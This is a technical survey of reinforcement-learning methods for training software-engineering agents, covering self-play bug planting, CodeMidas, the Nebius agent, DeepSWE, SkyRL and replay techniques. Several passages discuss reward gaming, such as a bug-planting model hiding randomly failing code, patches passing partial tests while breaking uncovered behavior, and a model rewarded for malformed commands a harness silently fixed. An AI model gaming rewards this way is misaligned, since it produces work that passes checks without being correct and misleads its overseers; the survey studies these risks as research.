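*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* reports gains of 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, starting from a 32-billion-parameter version of CWM that had not yet undergone reinforcement learning. The Meta team also trained the same starting model on human issues and tests, using the same container images, and it scored lower than the self-play model throughout training. The self-play model did better on issues written in ordinary language even though it had never trained on any.

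However, the difficulty reward worked only slightly better than a simpler one that gave 1 for any valid bug and −1 for an invalid one. The team suggests that a single number from a few attempts is too noisy to teach the model what makes a bug difficult.

The instructions for planting bugs mattered more. When told only to plant bugs, the model made trivial edits such as changing `var = 0` to `var = 1`, and training on these gave the worst results. Asking it to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing such deletions with reversals of past changes worked best. Training only on repairing bugs saved from earlier runs also did worse than full self-play.

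In theory, a clever enough model could earn the planting reward without producing anything useful. It could add code that fails at random about three-quarters of the time and hide it so well that no repair attempt finds it, or it could keep producing one narrow kind of bug and adjust only its difficulty. The team therefore recommends basing the tasks on many real projects and limiting how far the bug-planting strategy can drift from its instructions. The method is also expensive, since a standard training run used 512 H100 graphics processors.

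### CodeMidas: tasks from source code alone

*CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026), led by the Chinese company Xiaomi, generates tasks without using a project's issues, commits, documentation or existing tests. Its agents remove a working feature from a project, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The method produced 5,545 training tasks from 3,185 projects in 23 programming languages. That is fewer than two tasks per project, so CodeMidas gains variety but gives up most of the savings SWE-smith gets from sharing environments.

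An agent first looks for a feature that outside users can call and whose results they can observe, such as a command-line tool or a library function. It traces the code behind the feature, removes its core and adjusts the rest into a sensible starting point. It then writes a specification that defines the inputs, the required behavior and the public names but leaves the internal design open.

Another agent writes the tests by running the original program on ordinary inputs and edge cases, recording the results and turning them into checks. The original program does many things that the specification doesn't require, and a test that required all of them would reject correct solutions. The agent therefore reviews every check and loosens those that the specification doesn't support. For instance, a test may require a certain type of error but not the exact wording of its message, which the moto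 task from SWE-Gym required.

The agents also delete compiled files, cached copies and anything else that might contain the removed code. Each task then runs in six fresh containers. The tests must fail in the two that hold the incomplete project and pass in the four that hold the original solution.

Three further filters use repeated attempts by agents:

- **Leaks.** An agent searches the environment for leftovers that would let it skip the work. If a second review confirms such a shortcut, the task is dropped.
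- **Wrong verdicts.** A coding agent attempts the task four times, and a reviewing agent compares each solution with the specification. The task is dropped if the tests accept a wrong solution or reject a right one.
- **Difficulty.** A leading model makes several attempts, and only tasks with both successes and failures remain.

The remaining tasks are fairly large. The median reference solution changes 142 lines, compared with 34 in SWE-rebench V2, and about two-thirds of the solutions involve at least two source files.

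Ye and colleagues trained Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 model on these tasks with GRPO, using 32 attempts per task and a reward of 1 or 0 from the tests. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation and so avoided the bias it introduces.

| Test | Type of work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | long tasks in existing projects | 10.0% | 21.7% |
| ProgramBench | rebuilding a whole program | 4.5% | 21.5% |
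| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | command-line work | 63.7% | 72.2% |
| 200 held-out CodeMidas tasks | rebuilding a feature | 35.0% | 44.7% |

The ProgramBench score is the share of programs that pass at least 95% of their tests. The model also improved on SWE-bench Pro and on a test of translating C programs into Rust.

DeepSWE in this table is a benchmark from the company Datacurve, unrelated to the 2025 agent of the same name. According to Epoch AI, it has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects. Its creators wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so memorized fixes are unlikely to explain the gain.

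Filtering seems to have been worth more than additional tasks. Ye and colleagues compared training sets of different sizes, including one with about 8,000 tasks from before the cleaning, the container checks and the three filters:

| Training tasks | DeepSWE | Held-out CodeMidas tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filtered | 17.6% | 41.3% |
| 3,000 filtered | 19.1% | 43.2% |
| 5,545 filtered | 21.7% | 44.7% |
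| About 8,000 unfiltered | 17.1% | 40.2% |

The unfiltered set did slightly worse than a filtered set an eighth of its size. But the held-out CodeMidas tasks resemble the filtered training tasks, which may favor the filtered sets. On SWE-bench Pro, the full filtered set led the unfiltered one by only 0.6 points. The experiment removed all the quality steps together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

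The model's behavior also changed during training. Between early and late training, the average number of searches and file reads before its first edit rose from 27 to 40, and it ran a slightly wider range of checks on its finished code. On held-out tasks, attempts in which the model wrote and ran its own checks succeeded 4.2 percentage points more often than other attempts at the same task.

### Rebuilding whole programs

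Two later projects remove all of a program's source code instead of one feature. *ProgramGym* (Yang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a compiled program and its user documentation, and the agent has to write source code that reproduces the program's behavior. It contains 1,648 environments built from projects in C, C++, Go and Rust. The tests compare only external behavior, and a check removes any test that a dummy program can pass.

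Fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B on trajectories from these environments raised the average share of ProgramBench tests it passed from 34.9% to 42.8%. Without fine-tuning, the model reached 55.7% in a harness with separate stages for analysis, writing and review. The fine-tuned model scored 56.3% in the same harness, so fine-tuning added only 0.6 percentage points there.

RepoFactory, the system in *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), gives the agent a written specification instead of a compiled program. It produced 10,159 environments. A construction agent revises each one to make the required program larger and its parts more interdependent, using quick measurements of the code instead of trial attempts.

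The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on successful trajectories from a much larger Qwen model. Its score on NL2Repo-Bench, a test of building whole projects, rose from 23.8% to 46.4%. The model also improved from 65.8% to 72.2% on SWE-bench Verified, so practice at building projects from scratch carried over to repairing existing ones. Some of that gain may come from imitating a stronger model, which could also have helped with other kinds of tasks.

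### How generated tasks compare with real issues

Generated bugs differ from real ones. *SWE-Hub* (2026) points out that a small edit to one function usually causes a failure close to the edit, whereas real faults often come from interactions between distant parts of a program. Generated descriptions may also give away the solution, as some in SWE-rebench V2 do, while users describe symptoms. One R2E-Gym issue about the image library Pillow explains that the thumbnail function calls `load()` before `draft()`, which tells the agent what to change. The prompt had told the model writing the issue not to reveal the solution.

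In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) sorted bugs from several datasets by type and found that SWE-smith had too many simple logic errors, such as wrong conditions. To get more natural bugs, they asked an agent to add a new feature to a project and kept the cases where it accidentally broke existing tests. The resulting bugs had a mix of types closer to that of real bugs. They were also harder. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 41.4% of them, compared with 65.9% of the SWE-smith bugs.

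By other measures, these accidental bugs are less realistic. They involve 4.2 files on average, compared with 1.2 for both SWE-smith and SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 solves 70.8% of SWE-bench Verified, which is also closer to its result on SWE-smith than to its result on the accidental bugs.

What matters for training is whether such differences affect performance on real issues. Sonwane and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 5,621 trajectories from R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, which raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 49.9%. They then added about 1,200 trajectories from one source at a time:

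| Additional bugs | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
| Planted deliberately by an agent | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| Accidental, from adding features | 51.9% |

The first step shows that generated tasks transfer well to real issues, though the teacher's skill also contributed. The differences between sources are much smaller. Accidental bugs beat SWE-smith by 1.4 points, or about seven tasks, but adding them to a 14-billion-parameter model's training slightly lowered its score. Human-made changes from R2E-Gym were barely better than SWE-smith's artificial bugs.

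Training on generated descriptions also worked about as well as training on real ones. Jain and colleagues trained one model on 400 trajectories with real issues and another on 400 with generated issues and tests, and the models solved 28.0% and 27.8% of tasks, respectively. Yang and colleagues ran a similar test on SWE-smith's reversed pull requests, in which original issue texts led to a score of 7.8% and generated ones to 7.7%. Using a failing test as the description changed the agent's behavior more than its score. The trained model tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of 500 attempts, compared with 379 after training on generated issue texts.

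Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immersion in the GitHub Universe*, reach the less favorable conclusion that real data is inherently more effective than large amounts of synthetic data. They fine-tuned the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets, using the same teacher and procedure. The model scored 54.6% with SWE-smith, 54.8% with SWE-Gym and 64.0% with their own Scale-SWE, a set of 100,000 tasks from real pull requests.

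Their own results don't support that explanation very well. SWE-Gym's tasks are real, yet they were no better than SWE-smith's, and language models wrote Scale-SWE's issue descriptions and many of its tests. Scale-SWE also draws on 5,200 projects, compared with 11 for SWE-Gym and 128 for SWE-smith. It supplied 71,498 trajectories, while SWE-Gym, with five attempts per task, could have supplied at most about 12,200. Scale-SWE's advantage therefore probably comes at least partly from the variety of its projects and the number of its trajectories.

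The survey *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that recent work mixes generated tasks with real ones. *SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses real fixes as patterns for new bugs, and reports that the resulting tasks are more realistic, more varied and harder for leading agents than those from earlier generators.

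## The Nebius agent and DeepSWE: multi-turn learning from test results

SWE-Gym, SWE-smith and R2E-Gym all included working tests, but their developers used the tests only to select successful attempts for fine-tuning. In 2025, two other teams used test results as the reward for agents that work over dozens of turns, with no stronger model to imitate. At Nebius, Golubev and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model on tasks from the company's SWE-rebench. Together AI and a group called Agentica trained a 32-billion-parameter agent on R2E-Gym, described in *DeepSWE* (2025). The two agents started at 11% and 23% on SWE-bench Verified, and both ended at about 40%.

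### Choosing the Nebius tasks

Golubev and colleagues started with the 21,336 tasks in the first version of SWE-rebench and kept 7,249. They removed:

- tasks whose tests fail because of a missing import or attribute, since an agent would have to guess the name that the tests expect
- tasks that change more than seven files, or 500 lines or more
- tasks that a language model had given the worst rating for an unclear issue, excessive complexity or flawed tests
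- tasks with unstable tests, which they found by running the tests 50 times.

Fifty runs catch many more unstable tests than the three that Nebius later used for SWE-rebench V2. A test that fails at random in one run out of twenty has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but only an 8% chance of passing 50. The instability came mostly from calls to outside services and from rounding errors.

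### A warm-up on the model's own successes

The starting model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, solved 11.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Its main problem was that it didn't follow the harness's instructions, which require each turn to contain some reasoning and exactly one command in a marked block. Sometimes it left out the marker, and sometimes it wrote several commands in one turn. While working on a bug in the astronomy library astropy, for example, it wrote commands to create a script, fill it with code and run it, without waiting for any output. The harness rejects such turns with an error message.

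To fix this, Golubev and colleagues began with rejection fine-tuning. The model attempted each task ten times, with a worked example in its prompt, and 6,548 attempts (about 9%) passed the tests. They then fine-tuned the model on these attempts but masked every turn that had caused a formatting error, meaning they left its tokens out of the training loss. The masked turns stayed in the model's context, but it wasn't trained to produce them.

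This raised the score to 20.5%, even without the worked example in the prompt. Pan and colleagues had made a model worse by adding its own successes to its training data. Masking may be one reason the Nebius attempt went better, but the model, the tasks and the harness also differed.

### Three changes to GRPO

For reinforcement learning, the Nebius team used DAPO, which researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University had developed from GRPO for mathematics problems. *DAPO* (2025) changes how GRPO clips updates, which groups it learns from and how it averages over tokens.

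With ordinary clipping, a token in a successful attempt stops contributing to the update once its probability is 20% higher than when the model made the attempt. This limit hardly affects a token with a probability of 0.9, because 20% more would exceed 1. But a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing at 0.012. Unusual but useful commands therefore become more likely only slowly, and the model's attempts at a task grow more alike.

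DAPO raises the upper limit but leaves the lower one at 20%, because loosening it could push the probability of rare tokens to zero. Golubev and colleagues set the upper limit at 30% and later at 26%. The difference compounds over many rounds. A token that starts with a probability of 0.01 and reaches the limit ten times in a row ends at about 0.06 with a limit of 20%, and at about 0.14 with a limit of 30%.

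DAPO also drops groups in which every attempt passes or every attempt fails, since they only take up space in the batch and make each update noisier. It keeps sampling tasks until the batch contains only groups with mixed results, while the Nebius version simply discards attempts whose advantage is zero.

The third change gives every token equal weight, regardless of the length of its attempt. GRPO first averages over the tokens within each attempt and then over the attempts. If one attempt has 1,000 tokens and another has 9,000, each attempt gets half the weight, so a token in the short one counts nine times as much as a token in the long one. DAPO instead averages over all 10,000 tokens at once. This matters when an agent gets stuck and repeats the same command for thousands of tokens, because under GRPO the penalty for each of those tokens is very small.

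In *DAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 30 points on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest when trained with plain GRPO and 50 when trained with all the changes. Dropping groups without a signal added 8 points, unequal clipping added 2 and token-level averaging added 1. The other 9 came from two ways of handling answers that ran too long. The researchers added the changes one after another, so the size of each gain may depend on the order.

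### The penalty on long attempts

Golubev and colleagues also adapted DAPO's penalty for long answers. The original counts tokens, while theirs counts turns. If an attempt takes *n* turns and the maximum is *N*, the reward is

R = (1 if the tests pass, otherwise 0) + penalty

penalty = 0 if n < 10

penalty = (10 − n) / (N − 10) if n ≥ 10

The maximum was 40 turns in the first stage of training and 80 in the second, which gives these rewards:

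| Turns used | Pass, first stage | Fail, first stage | Pass, second stage | Fail, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 25 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.79 | −0.21 |
| 40 | 0 | −1 | 0.57 | −0.43 |
| 80 | – | – | 0 | −1 |

This rule is harsh because, in the first stage, an agent that fixes the bug on its fortieth turn gets the same reward as one that fails within ten turns. DAPO's original penalty begins only after four-fifths of the permitted length.

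The formula also has an odd effect on tasks that the agent never solves. If all ten attempts fail after different numbers of turns, their rewards are no longer equal, so the group provides a training signal. The shorter failures get a positive advantage, which trains the agent to give up sooner. This doesn't seem to have become a serious problem, since attempts in the second stage grew longer on average and more of them ended with the agent submitting a patch.

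### From 20.5% to 39.0%

In each round of the first stage, the model made ten attempts at each of 300 tasks, with a limit of about 65,000 tokens per attempt. Its score rose steadily and then leveled off. For the second stage, Golubev and colleagues doubled the token limit to 131,000 and also doubled the number of turns allowed. They cut the task pool to 2,028 by removing tasks the model had never solved and those it already solved at least about two-thirds of the time. The two stages together took more than 100 rounds on 128 H200 GPUs.

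| Model | SWE-bench Verified, pass@1 | SWE-bench Verified, pass@10 | SWE-rebench May 2025, pass@1 | SWE-rebench June 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.4% | 31.0% | 14.5% | 14.6% |
| After rejection fine-tuning | 20.5% | 43.0% | 22.5% | 21.0% |
| After the first stage | 35.7% | 54.6% | 36.5% | 31.2% |
| After the second stage | 39.0% | 58.4% | 35.0% | 31.7% |

The improvement appears on all three test sets, and most of it came from the first stage. The SWE-rebench tasks were not in the training data and are newer than the model, so memorized fixes can't explain the gain there.

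The benefit of the second stage is less certain. It added 3.3 points on SWE-bench Verified, but on SWE-rebench the score fell by 1.5 points for May and rose by 0.5 for June, both within the margin of error. The monthly sets are small (the pass@10 scores imply about 40 tasks each), so a modest improvement could easily go undetected. Some of the gain on SWE-bench Verified may come from the test conditions, because the team ran the first-stage model with the shorter context and the final model with the longer one.

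*DeepSeekMath* found that reinforcement learning made a model more reliable without raising pass@k. Reinforcement learning made the Nebius agent more reliable and also raised its pass@10 from 43.0% to 58.4%, even though rejection fine-tuning had already fixed much of the formatting problem. The agent therefore learned to solve some tasks that it had previously failed ten times in a row, though the earlier model might also have solved some of them with more attempts.

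The agent also became more consistent. Its pass@1 rose from about half its pass@10 after rejection fine-tuning to about two-thirds by the end of training. It still solves many tasks only occasionally, so a verifier that chooses among its attempts could raise the score further.

### DeepSWE: reinforcement learning without a warm-up

DeepSWE was trained by reinforcement learning alone, starting from Qwen3-32B, which could already reason at length before acting and solved 23% of SWE-bench Verified. At each training step, the model made eight attempts at each of 64 tasks from a set of about 4,500 in R2E-Gym. After 200 steps, which took six days on 64 H100 GPUs, it solved 42.2% of the benchmark. When given 16 attempts at each task, it solved 71.0% at least once (pass@16).

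Each step needed 512 containers at once. Running several experiments in parallel raised the number into the thousands and crashed Docker, the software that ran the containers. The team switched to Kubernetes, a system that spreads containers over many machines. To save time, it ran only some of each task's tests and stopped them after five minutes, whereas the official evaluation allows 30. An agent could therefore earn the reward for a patch that broke something the selected tests didn't cover.

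Like DAPO, DeepSWE's version of GRPO has a higher upper clipping limit and no penalty for drifting from the starting model. Together AI lists several further changes:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** This reduces GRPO's bias toward very easy and very hard tasks.
- **Leave-one-out baseline.** The baseline for an attempt is the mean reward of the other seven, without the attempt itself.
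- **Fixed length divisor.** The loss for each attempt is divided by the maximum length, not by the attempt's own length. As in DAPO, a token's weight no longer depends on how long the attempt was.
- **No entropy bonus.** Some methods reward a model for keeping its choices varied. In the team's experience, this made the choices more and more random until training collapsed.
- **Compact filtering.** Training ignores attempts that run out of time, tokens or steps.

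If one attempt out of eight passes, standard GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, compared with +1.00 for each pass when half of the attempts succeed. DeepSWE's rules give +1.00 and +0.57. The lone success therefore has less influence relative to a pass in the half-successful group, because DeepSWE doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its leave-one-out baseline probably made little difference, since it only multiplies every advantage by 8/7 when groups always have eight attempts.

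DeepSWE gained about 19 points from reinforcement learning, and the Nebius agent gained 18.5 after its warm-up. Both started reinforcement learning at slightly over 20%. The warm-up may mainly have taught the Nebius agent's older model to use its tools properly, which Qwen3-32B could already do.

Together AI also tried starting from models fine-tuned on Claude trajectories, but reinforcement learning brought no improvement within 100 steps. Reinforcement learning can still help after fine-tuning. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter agent that reached 57.8% after supervised fine-tuning on about 60,000 examples and 61.4% after reinforcement learning.

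The choice of training tasks also mattered. Training on SWE-smith or SWE-Gym produced little improvement, and often every attempt at a task failed. Tests that reject correct fixes may partly explain the poor results on SWE-Gym. R2E-Gym had enough tasks of intermediate difficulty for the model to keep learning.

According to Together AI, the trained agent often went beyond reproducing the bug by writing scripts to try unusual inputs and looking for existing tests that its change might break. It also used about 2,000 tokens to think about how to locate or fix a bug, but only 100 to 200 on simple steps such as running a script. The evidence is a few chosen examples, so it's unclear how common these behaviors were.

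### SkyRL and asynchronous rollouts

Reinforcement learning for agents wastes a lot of computing time on waiting. Graphics processors generate the text, while ordinary processors start the containers and run the tests. Nebius trained synchronously, so it could not update the model until the slowest attempt in the round had finished.

SkyRL, a system from the University of California, Berkeley and the company Anyscale, runs attempts asynchronously, so each proceeds at its own pace. Cao and colleagues used the first version to raise a 14-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 18.0% to 21.6%. *SkyRL-Agent* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) then split each attempt into three stages with separate queues: starting the container, running the agent and computing the reward. The graphics processors can therefore generate text for some attempts while others wait for containers or tests.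 This kept the processors about 90% busy and made generation 1.55 times as fast as only capping the number of attempts in progress.

The team used this system to train Qwen3-32B on the same 4,500 tasks as DeepSWE. The model's score rose from 24.4% to 39.4%, and training took 4,601 H100 hours, about half of DeepSWE's 9,180. Only part of the saving came from faster scheduling, because the agent also had a better code search tool during training, and the harness gave it hints when a command failed or it was running out of turns.

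Cao and colleagues tested DeepSWE in the same harness, with only a shell and a file editor, and it scored 36.4% instead of the published 42.2%. Some of DeepSWE's published gain therefore depends on its own harness and longer context.

### The dispute over unfinished attempts

Many attempts end because the agent runs out of turns, tokens or time before it submits a patch. The Nebius and DeepSWE teams disagree about whether to train on these attempts.

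Together AI masks these attempts whether or not the code passes the tests. An agent may fix the bug by its tenth turn without realizing it and then edit unrelated files until it runs out of turns. If the tests still pass, rewarding the attempt would also reinforce those edits. When only submitted patches can earn a reward, the agent has a reason to test its work and decide when it is done. In a trial with a 14-billion-parameter model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward. The agent also began to think less per step and take more steps.

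*DAPO* reports similar evidence from mathematics, where masking answers that exceeded the length limit raised the contest score from 30 to 36. The paper argues that penalizing such answers adds noise, because a model may be reasoning well when it reaches the limit.

Golubev and colleagues warn against masking long attempts, which leaves them out of training. In their runs, the agent was often repeating itself in these attempts. If training ignores them, the agent never gets a penalty for looping and may do it more often. Their own reward gives a failed attempt that uses every turn −1, the lowest possible value. They don't report a measured comparison with masking.

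In a group of eight attempts, two might pass, three end with a wrong patch and three loop until the turn limit. Without division by the standard deviation, each pass has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training on all eight makes the repeated commands less likely, while training that masks the three loops directly discourages only the wrong patches.

Together AI wants to avoid rewarding accidental successes, and the Nebius team wants to penalize loops. Giving every unfinished attempt a reward of zero and keeping it in the group can do both. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Arctic-SWE*. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model an eighth the size of DeepSWE, on 3,606 unchanged R2E-Gym tasks and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 47.4% to 62.0%. Their recipe differs from DeepSWE's in many other ways, so the result doesn't show how much this rule contributed.

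An attempt can also fix the issue and still receive a reward of zero. In early training for *SWE-Master*, about 20% of attempts ran out of turns or tokens, often because the agent kept writing and revising its own tests instead of submitting. About 24% of these unfinished attempts had fixed the issue. Giving every unfinished attempt zero lowered the average reward and eventually led to training collapse.

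To solve this, the team submitted whatever patch existed at the end and gave it half the normal reward if it passed. The harness also showed the agent how many turns it had left. Training masked only attempts that failed because of infrastructure faults, such as a container that would not start. The half reward may encourage agents to use up their turns, since a late fix still earns something. After training, many attempts lasted 120 to 140 of the 150 allowed turns.

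Whether to mask or penalize attempts that exceed the limit probably depends on why they exceed it. Masking makes sense if the limit mostly interrupts useful work, but the penalty is needed if the model tends to loop.

### How a sampling filter upset the Nebius run

Midway through training, the Nebius team upgraded vLLM, the program that generated text for the rollouts. The new version turned on two filters by default. Top-k allows only the *k* most likely tokens at each step, and min-p removes tokens whose probability is too small compared with that of the most likely token. Scores improved at first, since the filters prevent mistakes that come from sampling unlikely tokens, but the scores fell after 5 to 10 more rounds of training.

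This happened because the training program treated the tokens as if they had been drawn from the model's full range of choices. Suppose the model gives three possible tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the filter removes the last one. The other two now appear with probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33, but the training program still uses 0.6 and 0.3 to calculate how much the model has changed.

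Training also changes the probability of the missing third token, because probabilities must add up to 1 and making one token more likely makes the others less likely. Successful attempts lower its probability and failed attempts raise it, even though the filter keeps it from being sampled. Without the filter, it would sometimes be sampled, and its own updates would balance this effect.

Golubev and colleagues turned the filters off, and performance recovered. *Stale but Stable* (2026) describes another solution, to record which tokens the filter allowed and apply the same restriction in the training program. The paper's own experiments use the simpler option of sampling without filters.

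The problem is easy to miss because the setting may come from a software default. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) surveyed training software and published recipes. Of the 55 that disclosed their sampling settings, 7 trained on filtered samples without correction. The paper also found that neither clipping nor dividing by the filtered probabilities solves the problem. In one set of runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the uncorrected version's choices were far more random by the end than those of the versions without the mismatch.

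### Collapse after early success

The Nebius scores improved before they fell, so early improvement doesn't prove that a training method is sound. To test for soundness, Liu and colleagues picked 160 tasks that Qwen3.5-4B could solve at least once in four attempts and trained on them repeatedly. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them.

Training with two public recipes, one based on SkyRL and one on Prime Intellect's software, reached a success rate of about 70% and then became unstable. Training that gave unfinished and malformed attempts a reward of zero reached 74.5% but began to collapse after about 42 passes through the tasks. The harness had been silently repairing some badly formatted commands, so the model earned rewards for mistakes and made more of them. When the team checked the model's raw output instead, the collapse stopped, but the success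 rate stayed at around 80%.

The remaining problems came from the computing system. SkyRL-Agent's attempts overlap, but the model stays the same until they finish. In Arctic-SWE's system, generation continues during updates, so an attempt can begin with one version of the model and end with a later one. Liu and colleagues discard attempts that fall more than four versions behind. In one run, one generation engine was handling 186 requests while the others had 8 each, and 27 attempts per update became too old to use. Spreading the work evenly cut this to 0.8 and nearly halved the time per update. Discarding old attempts probably removes slow, long ones most often, which raises the same concern as masking unfinished attempts.

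The team also made the generation and training programs calculate probabilities more consistently and recomputed the model's stored working data after each update. With all these corrections, the success rate on the 160 tasks reached 95.8%. None of the techniques was new, and the full system ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

A later run on a larger, cleaned set of tasks showed a risk of dropping tasks that a model has mastered. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified peaked at 64.2% and then fell by 8.6 points over the next 200 updates, while its training reward barely changed. The model was forgetting tasks it no longer trained on, and its success rate on a sample of them fell from 95% to 85% within 150 updates. A 9-billion-parameter model trained the same way showed no such decline. The second Nebius stage also left out easy tasks, but its model was many times larger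 and may have been less likely to forget them.

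## Learning when most attempts fail: guidance, replay and milestones

The Nebius agent and DeepSWE learned from one pass-or-fail test result per attempt. That result doesn't show which actions helped, and the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt at it fails.

A small model can fail almost every attempt at much of a training set. *When Every Rollout Fails* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 3,200 runnable tasks from SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym. The model solved 342 of them almost every time and the other 2,858 less than 1% of the time. After training with GRPO, it could solve only 8.1% of the tasks it had failed at first, although the environments for the rest had cost just as much to build.

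The simplest remedy is to make more attempts at hard tasks. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), which trains a conversational agent, the agent had failed all four attempts at 112 tasks. With 16 attempts at each, it had both successes and failures on 70 of them. But if an agent has a 1% chance of success on each attempt at a task, it will still fail all 16 attempts 85% of the time.

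Some projects train another model to judge the agent's work, such as the critic in KAT-Coder-V2.5 or the model in SWE-RM that scores whole attempts. The methods below instead make greater use of hints, saved states and the tests themselves.

### Agent-RLVR: a second attempt with a hint

*Agent-RLVR* (Da, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct retry failed tasks with hints. The model first attempts a task on its own. If the tests fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads the issue, the reference patch and the error output, and writes a short hint. The hint contains a plan, an explanation of the error and the location of the code to change. The model then starts again with the hint in its prompt, and the tests are run on the new patch.

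The training set had 817 environments from 27 repositories, mostly from SWE-Gym. It yielded 8,186 trajectories, half of them successful. Some of the trajectories came from Claude, so the model was partly imitating a stronger model.

After a short round of supervised fine-tuning, Da and colleagues paired each success with an unaided failure on the same task and applied direct preference optimization (DPO). This method makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. Its loss for one pair is

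L = −log σ(β [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the successful attempt and y⁻ the failed one. π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model's preference for the successful attempt over the failed one grows relative to the frozen copy's. Da and colleagues collected all the trajectories in advance and ran a single round, so their model, unlike the Nebius agent, never learned from attempts it made after being updated.

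| Training | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 9.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, with hinted attempts | 16.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, without hinted attempts | 20.8% |
| DPO, without hinted attempts | 19.8% |
| DPO, with hinted attempts | 22.4% |

Hints accounted for only 2.6 points, or 13 tasks, of the improvement from 9.4% to 22.4%, which is within the reported uncertainty of about 3.6 points. They made a somewhat larger difference when the model had 32 tries per task (38.4% with hints, 34.2% without).

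The hints also helped less during data collection than one might expect, given that their writer had seen the answer. They raised the average number of solved training tasks from 138 to 165 out of 817. One reason may be that the harness had only two fixed stages, finding the code and editing it, so the model could not test its patch and try again.

Hinted attempts can also teach bad habits. The model is prompted to explain its reasoning as if it had no hint, and the published algorithm stores the attempt with the issue but not the hint. A model trained on such examples may learn to go straight to a file that nothing in the issue points to. This could be why supervised fine-tuning gave worse results when it included hinted attempts, though Da and colleagues suspect overfitting to the hint prompt.

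### Feedback without a teacher, and help in mid-attempt

A model's own failed attempt can serve as the hint. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) resets the repository after a failure, shows the model its failed patch and the test output, and lets it try once more. Both attempts enter the same GRPO group with their own rewards, so one successful retry is enough to make a group of failures useful for training.

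With Qwen3.5-4B, this raised the first-attempt score on SWE-bench Verified to 41.7%, compared with 38.9% for ordinary GRPO. A version whose second attempts had no feedback reached 40.4%, so about half of the gain came from making more attempts.

The same experiments show that feedback can lower the success rate of a model that has not learned to use it. The GRPO model solved 18.6% of the tasks it had just failed when it made a fresh attempt, but only 15.7% when it saw its failed patch and the test output. Feedback raised the rate from 17.0% to 19.0% for the model trained on recovery. Showing that model only the failed patch lowered the rate to 15.7%, perhaps because it kept building on a wrong idea.

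SPLICE, a method from Hou and colleagues, provides help in the middle of an attempt. A stronger model picks a point in a failed trajectory and writes a few short continuations from there. The model in training then finishes the task.

In one task, dask, a Python library for large datasets, crashed when saving an empty array. The stronger model went back to the end of turn 20 and wrote three continuations, and the learner finished each one three times. The first continuation never led to a passing patch, the second did once, and the third did all three times. SPLICE discarded the first and trained the learner on the other two, with weights of about 0.12 and 0.88.

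After this training, the 8-billion-parameter model could solve 18.9% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 8.1% after GRPO. Training on the stronger model's complete solutions gave 15.9%, even though that approach found a working solution more often. Short corrections may be easier to learn from because the learner has already shown that it can do the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, SPLICE beat GRPO by 9.8 points with this model but by only 2.8 points with the much stronger Qwen3.5-9B.

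### Counterfactual Rollout Replay: trying the other choice

A saved state can also show which decisions mattered, with no stronger model involved. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, choose up to four steps in each attempt, preferring steps where the model was uncertain and steps that edit files or run commands. For each one, they restore the sandbox, the isolated copy of the project in which the agent works, to its state just before the step and have the model take a different action. The model continues from there to the end, and the tests judge the result. The advantage of the original step is

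Aₜ = R(original attempt) − R(alternative attempt)

where R is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. All other steps keep the usual advantage, the attempt's reward minus the group mean.

Suppose three attempts out of eight pass, so the mean is 0.375. A chosen step then gets one of these values:

| Original attempt | Alternative | Usual advantage | Advantage with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | +0.625 | +1 |
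| Passes | Passes | +0.625 | 0 |
| Fails | Passes | −0.375 | −1 |
| Fails | Fails | −0.375 | 0 |

In one training example, the agent had to fix a numerical precision bug. It opened the test file at turn 3, found the relevant tolerance there and submitted a correct patch. In the replay it opened the documentation instead, never found the right tolerance and failed. Turn 3 therefore received an advantage of +1.

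A single replay is weak evidence, because the model's later choices are random too. If both actions lead to success 40% of the time, the two outcomes still differ in 48% of comparisons, and the step gets +1 or −1 by luck. These errors average out only over many attempts.

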